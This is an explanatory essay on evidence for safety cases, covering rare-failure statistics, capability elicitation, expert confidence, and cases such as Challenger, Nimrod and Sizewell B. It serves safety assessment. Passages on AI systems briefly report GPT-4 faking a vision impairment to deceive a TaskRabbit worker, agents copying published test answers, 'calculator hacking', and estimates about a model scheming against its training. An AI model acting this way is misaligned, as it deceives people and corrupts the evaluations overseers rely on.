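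Most of these forecasts concerned the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. Calculating this chance takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts are also sensitive to which ten prompts happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues tested them on at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had started with, and all the prompts came from the same source. They did not test the forecasts against attackers who change their approach after a refusal.

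#### Methods from 2026

Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper way to measure p for a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. With k answers, the estimate is

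p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_original(x)/P_altered(x)

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. With 500 answers, the method can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, for which ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answers at all. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, which most developers of leading models do not give outsiders.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. They generate random prompts, keep those with the worst results, search for similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for extremely long answers, and needed as few as 200 prompts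 for an estimate. Their prompts are strings of word fragments chosen by a mathematical rule, so we can use the results to compare models under the same conditions, but not to estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

None of these methods removes the need for realistic prompts. Williams and colleagues' simulation has realistic prompts but is unlikely to include very rare events. They note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

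### When nobody can elicit a dangerous ability

Some safety cases claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network without help. One genuine success refutes this claim, however many attempts failed before it. Failed attempts support the claim only to the extent that the testers tried hard enough to elicit the ability. A confidence interval for the success rate applies only to attempts made with the same effort, so it does not show what the model could do with better prompts, better tools or more computing power.

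The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If a tester had stopped every run at 10 million tokens and repeated the test 1,000 times, they could have reported a success rate below 0.3%. That figure would have been correct for the 10-million-token limit, but it would not have applied to an attacker who used more tokens.

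AISI also estimated the length of hacking task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. If a score is still rising when the testers stop, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

More computing can raise models' scores on one benchmark and have little effect on another. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models larger token budgets on several benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the average score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points. However, the researchers used only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Scores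 on HealthBench, a medical test, barely changed when the budget rose from 16,000 to 10 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to each problem and counted it as solved if any answer was correct. This raised scores by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks where they tried it. Such scoring would be too generous for an assistant whose user cannot tell which answer is right, but it suits a claim about hacking, because attackers can usually see whether they got in. On one exam, extra submissions raised scores by 25 points when the testers told the models whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they did not.

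A safety case that relies on failed attempts should therefore show how the score changed with effort. The claim is more credible if the score stopped rising well before the largest budget, although different tools might raise it again. Testers also need to read records of the runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that errors in using tools account for more than half of the failures in many evaluations. Fixing the software may eliminate such failures. Testers need to check successes too, because some agents with web access copied a test's published answers.

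Even adequate testing goes out of date as people find better ways to use a model. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that leaves a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. If the improvements exceed the margin, the developer must write a new case.

### The case for statistical tests

Despite these problems, statistical tests have advantages that are hard to get any other way. Another team can rerun a test with the same prompts and scoring rules to check the result. Williams and colleagues found the 21-fold error because they finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates.

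Tests also allow fair comparisons between models. When two models answer the same questions, an analyst can compare them question by question, so a set that happens to be difficult does not favour either. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal variance, comparing them this way halves the number of questions needed for a given precision. Comparison is harder, but still possible, when models pass nearly every test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on the kinds of input where failures are most common and corrects its estimates for this uneven sampling. It found that the failure rates of models with over 99.9% accuracy still differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

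Large samples can also expose faults that a reader would miss. Someone reading 100 of GPT-5.4's replies would have had about a 3% chance of seeing calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later applied their method to that model, and the automated search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it before releasing the model. However, this is one fairly common fault and does not show how well the method finds rarer ones.

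Angell and colleagues found many more harmful answers by asking the same questions repeatedly. When they took Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they took 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one. Some of these may be false alarms by the AI model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. But when the same judge assessed another model, Olmo-3-7B, it flagged at least one answer for only 18% of the requests. Unless it made far more mistakes about Llama's answers, most of the 74% of requests did produce a harmful answer.

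## Numbers, expert judgement and evidence about process

Some numbers in safety cases come from observation, as when testers count harmful answers. Many others are an expert's estimate of how likely something is. Such an estimate is still a judgement, but stating it as a number rather than in words lets an assessor compare it with a target, use it in a calculation and check it against events. If a forecaster is 95% confident of sun on each of 100 days and it rains on 40 of them, the forecaster was overconfident. If the forecaster had only called sun "likely" each day, it would be much harder to say whether that was a mistake.

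### A "fair chance" in Cuba

Verbal estimates can also hide disagreement about how likely something is. In early 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They gave the plan a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the general who led the review, later said he had meant about 30%, but White House officials took the phrase as encouragement. About 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs that April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

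In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) defend the use of numbers with the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because people interpreted "fair chance" differently. A figure of 30% would have exposed the misunderstanding, but it would still have been an informed guess, and President Kennedy might have gone ahead anyway.

### Challenger's cold seals

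Bloomfield and Rushby's example on the other side is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in one of the booster rockets had let hot gas escape. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. At lift-off it was about 36°F (2°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he could not quantify his concern when asked to.

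Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave estimates closer to 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The flight record could not support the managers' figure. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident, and by the zero-failure bound, 24 successes show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a loss per flight is below about 12%.

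Challenger is therefore a strong argument against unsupported numbers but a weaker one against numbers in general. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was also a number, and it was fairly good. A calculation might have helped Boisjoly too, since three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, later used data from the earlier flights to estimate at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure in such cold. But nobody had that estimate the evening before the launch, and anyone who simply ranked numbers above words would have sided with the managers.

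### When there is nothing to count

Assessors rely on process evidence mostly where nobody can count failures or calculate how likely they are. For example, no test can show that engineers have thought of every hazard at a plant. An assessor can ask who drew up the list of hazards, what experience they had, which method they followed and whether anyone independent reviewed it.

Process evidence also shows whether other evidence is trustworthy. Weaver and colleagues call this "backing" evidence. If testers record 3,000 shutdowns without a failure, the assessor still needs to know that they were competent and tested the version of the software that the plant will use. Good records and trained staff don't make the shutdown system work, but without them the 3,000 successes could be very weak evidence that it does.

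Evidence of a bad process is often more informative than evidence of a good one. An assessor has reason to reject test results if the developers cannot say which version they tested, but a program with perfect records may still contain a serious mistake.

#### Do stricter processes produce fewer faults?

Standards such as DO-178C and IEC 61508 assume that software built by a stricter process will fail less often. McDermid's *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* examines how much evidence there was for this and questions some of the assumptions behind the standards. Weaver, McDermid and colleagues explain why the evidence is hard to collect. The failure rates involved are very low, investigators struggle to tell whether software contributed to an accident, and companies keep their failure data secret.

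One of the few direct comparisons comes from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft built by Lockheed. In the 1990s, British analysts examined its software by static analysis, studying the code without running it. They found safety-critical errors in code certified to Level A, the strictest level of DO-178B (the predecessor of DO-178C). The rate of remaining errors did not differ significantly between Level A and Level B code.

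The programming language seemed to matter much more. Code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for analysis, had a tenth as many errors as code in ordinary Ada, which had a tenth as many as code in C. Choosing a language is part of the development process, so this suggests some process choices have large effects even if the official levels do not. However, different teams wrote the programs for different purposes, so the language may not account for the whole difference.

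Even the comparison of levels is in dispute. Chapman (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, quotes Dewi Daniels, who led one of the teams of analysts, as calling the analysis "flawed". Daniels's team had to start before anyone had tested the code, so he thought the errors in the code showed nothing about how well DO-178B's checks work. In another message in the same source, he says that most of the software his team analysed had not yet gone through those checks. Chapman, who also worked on the project, asked whether this was true of all the code or only of the parts Daniels had seen.

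Engineers were still arguing in 2019 about an analysis from around 1996, which suggests how little evidence there is. The good safety record of airliner software is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that stricter development makes software safer. Nearly all airliner software follows the same guidelines, so there is no comparable group of airliners whose software was developed less strictly.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, suggest that assessors could reduce a claim by at least two safety integrity levels if it relies on process evidence. A supplier who had followed the methods for a system that fails less than once in 1,000 demands could then claim only that it fails less than once in ten. This discount is severe, and there is too little data to tell whether it is right.

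### What a failure probability leaves out

An expert who says that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands may be almost certain or only fairly confident, and this difference can matter more than the figure.

Suppose the expert has doubt x that the failure probability is below y. In other words, the expert is 99% confident if x is 0.01. The most pessimistic view consistent with this is that the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and on every demand if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

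(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 99% confidence in "below 0.001", this is about 0.011, or 11 times the claimed limit. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Making the claim ten times stricter barely helps, because 99% confidence in "below 0.0001" still gives about 0.0101.

To support a failure probability of 0.001, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true probability is below 0.0001. Even an expert who thought the system was probably perfect would need 99.9% confidence that it was. For a target of one failure in 100,000 demands, the required confidence is above 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

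#### Twelve experts and one safety function

Doubt matters even under milder assumptions than the worst case, which is deliberately extreme. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge the safety function of a nuclear system. The experts heard a 20-minute presentation, could request more information, and then discussed their judgements. Three gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, yet their average failure probability was 0.01, which is at that limit.

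The average was so high because it included the small chance that the system was much worse than it seemed. A system can be ten or a hundred times worse than expected but no better than perfect, so uncertainty tends to raise the average. An assessor who thinks a system probably belongs at one safety integrity level therefore has good reason to credit it with the level below.

#### Sizewell B

This kind of doubt was central to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The plant's software-based protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would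 be acceptable, partly because the plant also had a simpler protection system that did not use software.

Regulators accepted the revised figure based on qualitative evidence, including the quality of the development process, together with extensive analysis of the code. After the regulators licensed the reactor, engineers ran many realistic tests, which supported a figure of one failure in 1,000 with high confidence. The judgement turned out well, but one success is little evidence of how reliable such judgements are.

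Nobody had stated how confident the regulators were, or how confident they needed to be. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that if they were reasonably confident of no more than one failure in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as certain. By the formula, "reasonable confidence" would have had to mean 99.91%. Members of a British study group later suggested that nuclear companies should have to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in their risk estimates, but by 2011 regulators had not adopted the idea.

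#### How a few tests reduce the doubt

Realistic tests help a great deal, because a single success rules out a system that fails every time. Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst-case chance of failure for an expert who starts out 90% or 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The table gives their figures, which rest on the usual assumptions about testing.

| Demands met without failure | Expert 90% confident | Expert 99% confident |
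|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

After 50 successes, the expert with 99% confidence can use a figure close to the original claim. Tests alone would need about 9,200 successes to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The expert's result therefore depends mostly on the expert's opinion, and is only as reliable as that opinion.

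The worst case in this calculation never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes, because the expert has said nothing about smaller values. It can fall further if the expert thinks the system may be perfect, perhaps because the program is very simple and someone has proved it correct. If the expert's 99% includes a 90% chance of perfection, the worst case after 100 successes is 0.00008. A proof can therefore lower the worst-case estimate even when the assessor is not sure its assumptions hold.

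Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, use the same idea to explain how aircraft software can be safer than anyone could show by testing. Let c be the confidence that the software has no dangerous fault, and q the chance of a dangerous failure on each flight if it does have one. The chance of n flights without such a failure is

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^n

The second part shrinks as the flights add up, but the first does not. If c is 90%, there is at least a 90% chance that the software will never fail dangerously, even over hundreds of millions of flights. Process evidence is therefore valuable for long-lived systems, provided it can justify 90% confidence. It is not enough alone, because among ten aircraft types with this confidence, one would probably have a dangerous fault. Certifiers also need flight experience, which they can gather while the fleet is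 still small.

### Adding up confidence in a whole safety case

Since a safety case may contain hundreds of claims, several researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in its main conclusion from confidence in its parts. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of these methods for NASA. Five use Bayesian belief networks, which represent how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, which represent uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. One takes a weighted average.

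Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed some of the inputs. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the exercise. The table shows results from two of the nine.

| Change to the inputs | Calculated support for safety before | After |
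|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 85% to 0.1% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Evidence about one of 21 hazards changes from good to very poor | 80.1% | 76.5% |
| Analysts then treat 19 of the well-controlled hazards as one | 76.5% | 7.9% |

In the first row, someone who barely trusts the list of hazards is still 86% confident that the system is safe. In the second, good evidence about 20 hazards hides a serious problem with another. The third row changes only how analysts divide up the hazards, which is partly arbitrary, yet the result goes from acceptable to completely unacceptable.

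A method for judging process evidence failed in a different way. The assessor rates a list of hazards on whether different people wrote and checked it, whether records show who attended the workshops, and whether there is information about their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long record of incompetence who worked independently and attended every workshop. Their list would get a very high rating because it meets all three criteria, with the record of incompetence counting as information about their competence.

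The inventors had offered little evidence that their methods worked. In one experiment, 31 students judged parts of arguments on a five-point scale. The method's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as the students' own judgements varied when they judged the same thing twice. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had only seen a presentation about it.

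Graydon and Holloway recommend that nobody rely on such a method to approve a critical system until there is strong evidence that its results are trustworthy. Researchers could check whether different analysts get similar results from the same safety case, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Until then, a calculated figure may be worse than an opinion in words, because people tend to trust it more.

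#### The reply from Bloomfield and Rushby

Bloomfield and Rushby answered in their 2025 report that most of these absurd results come from calculating confidence too early. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for objections and resolve them, then check that the conclusion follows logically from claims they accept as true. They calculate confidence only after that. Reviewers would not accept a list of hazards that has a 0.1% chance of being complete, so they would never reach the calculation in the first row of the table. If they did accept the list, the new method would multiply confidence in the list by confidence in the rest of the argument, so 85% confidence in the list and 90% in the rest would give 76.5% overall.

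This deals with the extreme examples, but milder ones can go uncaught. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their method, like most, is not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. They rely on reviewers to reject such a claim beforehand. Reviewers would surely reject a claim held with 5% confidence, but they might accept one held with 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby's reply also consists of reasoning and worked examples, but Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments and accident records.

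Bloomfield and Rushby have given up two earlier methods for general use. One multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, and the other added up the doubts. Both give very low confidence in large safety cases. If each claim rests on four others and confidence at the bottom is 99%, multiplication gives 96% one level up, then 85%, 52% and finally 7%. The new method takes into account why an argument has several parts. For example, having both testing and code analysis can raise confidence if each finds faults that the other would miss.

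#### Numbers as a guide to weak points

A calculated figure can be useful even if nobody trusts its exact value. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) acknowledge that experts' estimates are inconsistent and that software can turn several rough guesses into a falsely precise 73.3662625%. They therefore examine how much the calculated confidence changes when they alter one input.

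They tried this on a safety case for an imaginary train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. Their program flagged that a reviewer called Jane Green had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other test and analysis reports. When the program treated all her approvals as doubtful, confidence in the main claim fell by about two-thirds. The fall is large enough to show that someone should check her work, so its exact size doesn't matter. An assessor reading the reports one at a time might not have noticed how much depended on her.

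Bloomfield and Rushby give numbers a similar role in their 2022 report. They treat the calculated probability as a "useful but inexact" addition to the logical check, mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where a less critical system needs less work. Reviewers also list the doubts that remain and judge whether each risk is acceptable. The final decision is a written human judgement that draws on all of this.

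This division of work seems sensible. A number that is ten points too high can still show where to look, but the same error could be disastrous in a decision to approve a reactor.

### Probabilities for AI safety cases

Developers of AI models have even fewer failures to count, and many of their claims concern how people will behave. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put probabilities on such claims. They used a published outline of a safety case arguing that a model cannot give dangerous help to hackers. One of its claims is that the developer would take the model offline within a day if the case turned out to be wrong. To judge that claim, somebody has to predict whether executives would give up the revenue.

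Barrett and colleagues replaced human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024. They gave each copy a role, such as economist or policy analyst. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then estimate again. The researchers stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the answers were close enough together.

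They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's users, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, for example by answering "40%" every time when 40% of the events happen. The panel gave fewer extreme answers than the users, so some of its advantage may have come from caution.

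The researchers then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in the safety case. For seven of them, the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 69% for serious attacks staying undisclosed and 67% for developers having reasons not to shut a model down. The estimate for the eighth, a model that schemes and gets around its training, was 19%.

When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Outsiders can therefore reproduce the estimates, which they cannot easily do with a developer's private opinion. But Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always answered "medium" would be repeatable too. Fifty copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, and the panel's seven answers were so similar that it may not have distinguished between the questions very well. Some of the estimates also seem hard to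 prove wrong. For example, executives may shut a model down even if they have reasons not to.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues also calculated confidence in a small part of the safety case, using the two methods that Bloomfield and Rushby later stopped recommending for general use. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. With their example probabilities, adding up the doubts left a confidence of zero. They still found the exercise useful because it made them examine the argument more closely and helped them decide which flaws a developer should fix first.

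#### Risk limits in numbers and in words

The required confidence is far higher for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its model meets Buhl and colleagues' limit, a one in ten million chance per year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer also believes that if the model exceeds the limit, the chance is at most one in 1,000 per year. The 5% doubt alone could contribute a chance of up to one in 20,000 per year, which is 500 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the developer would need more than 99.99% confidence.

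This may be one reason developers have mostly described their thresholds in words. Barrett and colleagues quote Anthropic's definition of its second safety level, which covers models with "early signs of dangerous capabilities" whose information is not yet useful, for example because it is unreliable. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a model fits that description. But an exact limit on deaths per year would not remove the disagreement if their estimates of those deaths were also a matter of opinion.

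Developers measure some of what goes into these judgements. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4 could help people plan to acquire biological weapons. Participants with the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Deciding what these scores meant for the risk of an attack still took judgement. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them as a precaution.

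#### When one transcript outweighs an average

An assessor can sometimes learn more from a single conversation than from a score. In 2023, OpenAI reported a test in which GPT-4 tried to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment.

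Suppose this was the only one of 10,000 test conversations in which GPT-4 didn't tell the truth. Its honesty score would be 99.99%, but that score would be almost irrelevant to a claim that the model never knowingly deceives people, because the transcript refutes the claim. The transcript would also show why the model said something false, which the score leaves out. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle and one that invents a disability to get help both say something false, but only the second does so to get its way.

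Averages across different tests can hide such a finding, just as good evidence about 20 hazards hid the problem with another. Engineers normally investigate a failed safety test before deciding to overlook it, however many other tests the system has passed. Testers of AI models who followed the same rule would read the conversations behind the worst results to find out what caused them.

A transcript can mislead too. Someone who searches a million conversations can probably find a shocking one, and a model's written reasoning may not be what determined its answer. In OpenAI's example, researchers had also helped the model with the task. The conversation showed that GPT-4 could deceive someone in those circumstances, but OpenAI would still have had to count cases among ordinary users to learn how often it would happen with them.

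## Direct and indirect evidence, in machines and in AI models

The CAPTCHA conversation is direct evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone, because OpenAI's testers recorded it doing so. A high score on an exam about persuasion would be indirect evidence for the same claim, because an assessor would have to infer that the model could use that knowledge on a real person. Engineers generally prefer direct evidence, but they use "direct" in at least three senses, and the same document can be direct in one sense and indirect in another.

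### Three meanings of "direct"

Some engineers call evidence direct if it is about the product, such as a test of the finished system, rather than about the process that made it, such as a certificate for its developers. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues use the word this way in *Safety Justification Frameworks*, where they warn that following a standard does not always give direct evidence that a nuclear control system behaves as it should.

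Others call evidence direct when it comes from measuring the property instead of inferring it. In this sense, an engineer who times the shutdown program as it runs has direct evidence of its speed, while a worst-case timing analysis gives indirect evidence because the engineer calculates the speed, even though the calculation is just as much about the product.

British air traffic control uses the term "direct evidence" in its own way. In the software guidance in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019), direct evidence bears on the claim itself, while "backing" evidence shows that the direct evidence is credible and soundly based. Weaver and colleagues use "backing" in much the same way. Test results might be direct evidence that a radar display never shows an aircraft in the wrong place.

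In this guidance, direct evidence can come from analysis of the design as well as from testing and service experience. For a claim that software won't run out of memory or processor time, the guidance ranks analysis above testing at the top three of its five levels of rigour, probably because testers can't be sure they have produced the worst case. At the top two levels, it doesn't list service experience as an accepted source.

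Suppose the testers of the shutdown system log which version of the program they used in each test. An engineer who reserves "direct" for evidence about the product would call the log indirect, because it is about the testing process. An engineer who cares about measurement would call it direct evidence that the tests used the current version, because anyone can read the version numbers. The Civil Aviation Authority, whose guidance uses almost the same example, would agree. But for the claim that the program shuts the plant down, the log is only backing for the test results.

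How direct the log is depends on the claim, as with the proof of the shutdown program. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, similarly think that an assessor can judge whether evidence is sufficient only against a specific claim. From here on, "direct" again means observed in the system itself.

### What each inference costs

Direct evidence needs fewer inferences than indirect evidence, and small doubts about each inference add up. Suppose an assessor needs five inferences to get from a developer's certificate to the conclusion that the plant will shut down, and each has a 95% chance of being sound if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are sound is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

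If one step fails, the certificate no longer supports the conclusion, but the plant may still shut down correctly. The remaining 23% is therefore not the chance that the system is unsafe.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) try to make such steps visible in their templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe. A safety case writer who replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a supposedly equivalent thing must add a "side claim" to justify the swap. If engineers test a sensor in a simulator, for example, the side claim might be that simulated fog affects it in the same way as real fog.

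The templates also include "defeaters", which are reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the plant failed to shut down. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as discovering that the testers used the wrong version. Much of the doubt about AI models' test results is undercutting.

### Thirty years of Nimrods

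Direct evidence can also mislead when people apply it to the wrong claim. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct in a bay next to one of the tanks. The bay had no fire detector or extinguisher.

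The hazard had built up in stages. Nimrods entered service in 1969 with a hot-air duct in that part of the aircraft. Engineers added another duct in 1979. In the 1980s they added in-flight refuelling, which gave fuel a new way to escape.

BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, mainly to find such hazards. Haddon-Cave found that the work was weakened by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The company left about 40% of the hazards open, including the danger of fire from the ducts. The Ministry of Defence's project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate.

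The long service was direct evidence about how often Nimrods had crashed, but very indirect evidence about whether the design contained a serious hazard. Suppose the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind. By the zero-failure bound, that record is consistent with a rate of up to one such fire per 100,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would lose an aircraft every ten years on average. The hours flown before engineers added the second duct and in-flight refuelling are even weaker evidence, because the aircraft was different then.

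An inspection of the bay would have been poor evidence about the accident rate, but it could have shown that fuel might reach a duct hot enough to ignite it, which the safety case needed to establish.

### Counting leaks instead of fires

Accidents are rare in a reasonably safe system, so an accident count changes too slowly to give much warning. Leaks and near misses are more common, and if they are early stages of the same kinds of accident, they can reveal a problem years sooner.

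Suppose a fleet has 40 fuel leaks a year and one leak in 400 starts a fire, so there is one fire every ten years on average. If worn seals double the number of leaks to 80 a year, the expected number of fires doubles too. Engineers who count leaks will notice the change within a year, because chance alone would almost never produce 80 leaks when the average is 40. If they counted only fires, they would probably miss it, because the chance of seeing no fires in five years falls only from 61% to 37%.

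A single near miss can be enough to show that a hazard is real. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which landed safely. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call. The incident showed that a duct could burst and let hot air reach parts of the aircraft that were supposed to stay cool, though it was weak evidence of how often ducts burst.

A leak count also has weaknesses. It can fall because crews stop reporting leaks, or rise because they start reporting them properly. The proportion of leaks that cause fires can also change, for instance if engineers move a hot duct closer to the fuel pipes. People may also find near misses reassuring. Several space shuttles returned with damaged booster seals before the Challenger accident, and some managers took their safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable.

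The Civil Aviation Authority discourages that reading in its software guidance. If service experience fails to show that software meets a safety requirement, the supplier should treat this as evidence that the software is not safe to enter service, unless there is a documented argument for using it anyway.

### From a feared cyberattack to a score

Developers of AI models use substitute tasks to test for dangerous abilities, because they can't wait for accidents or cause the harm they fear. Goemans and colleagues set out the reasoning in a 2024 safety case template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Barrett and colleagues later used this template when they tried to put probabilities on a safety case.

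The template starts with risk models, which describe who might misuse the AI model and what kind of damage they might do. The developer derives proxy tasks from these risk models, decides how to test the AI model on them, and connects the results to the main claim. The table shows these steps for an invented example.

| Stage | Example | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | An unskilled criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers | Other serious harms are covered elsewhere in the case |
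| Risk model | The model finds a weakness in the hospital's software for the criminal | The model could not help much in some other way |
| Proxy task | Find a weakness in a practice program | A model that could find the real weakness could also find this one |
| Test setting | The model gets standard tools and a day of computing time | Criminals would not get much more out of it |
| Score | No successes in 50 attempts | The scoring is correct and the sample is large enough |

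The proxy task should be easier than the real one. If any model that could help the criminal could also solve the practice program, a model that fails on the practice program can't help the criminal. If the practice program is harder than the hospital's software, failure shows very little. Because the proxy should be easier, success on it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, only that the developer needs a different argument.

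*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises the template for supporting one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with evidence but no argument connecting the two. This claim needs an argument because testers build their exercises from kinds of attack they already know, and a model's failure at those doesn't by itself show that it can't invent a new one.

The template has also become less useful for the strongest models, because they pass the tests for dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's decision that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest it has set. OpenAI can no longer argue that they lack dangerous cyber abilities, so its case has to rest on safeguards.

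### Exam results and laboratory results

In biology, researchers have compared a proxy with something closer to the feared harm, which is that a model might help someone without training to make a dangerous virus. The easiest proxy to measure is an exam score. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 44%.

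A beginner with such a model may still do worse than an expert, because laboratory work also takes manual skill and patience, and a beginner may not know which question to ask or which answer to trust.

The research organisation Active Site tested this in a randomised trial and reported the results in 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

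| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

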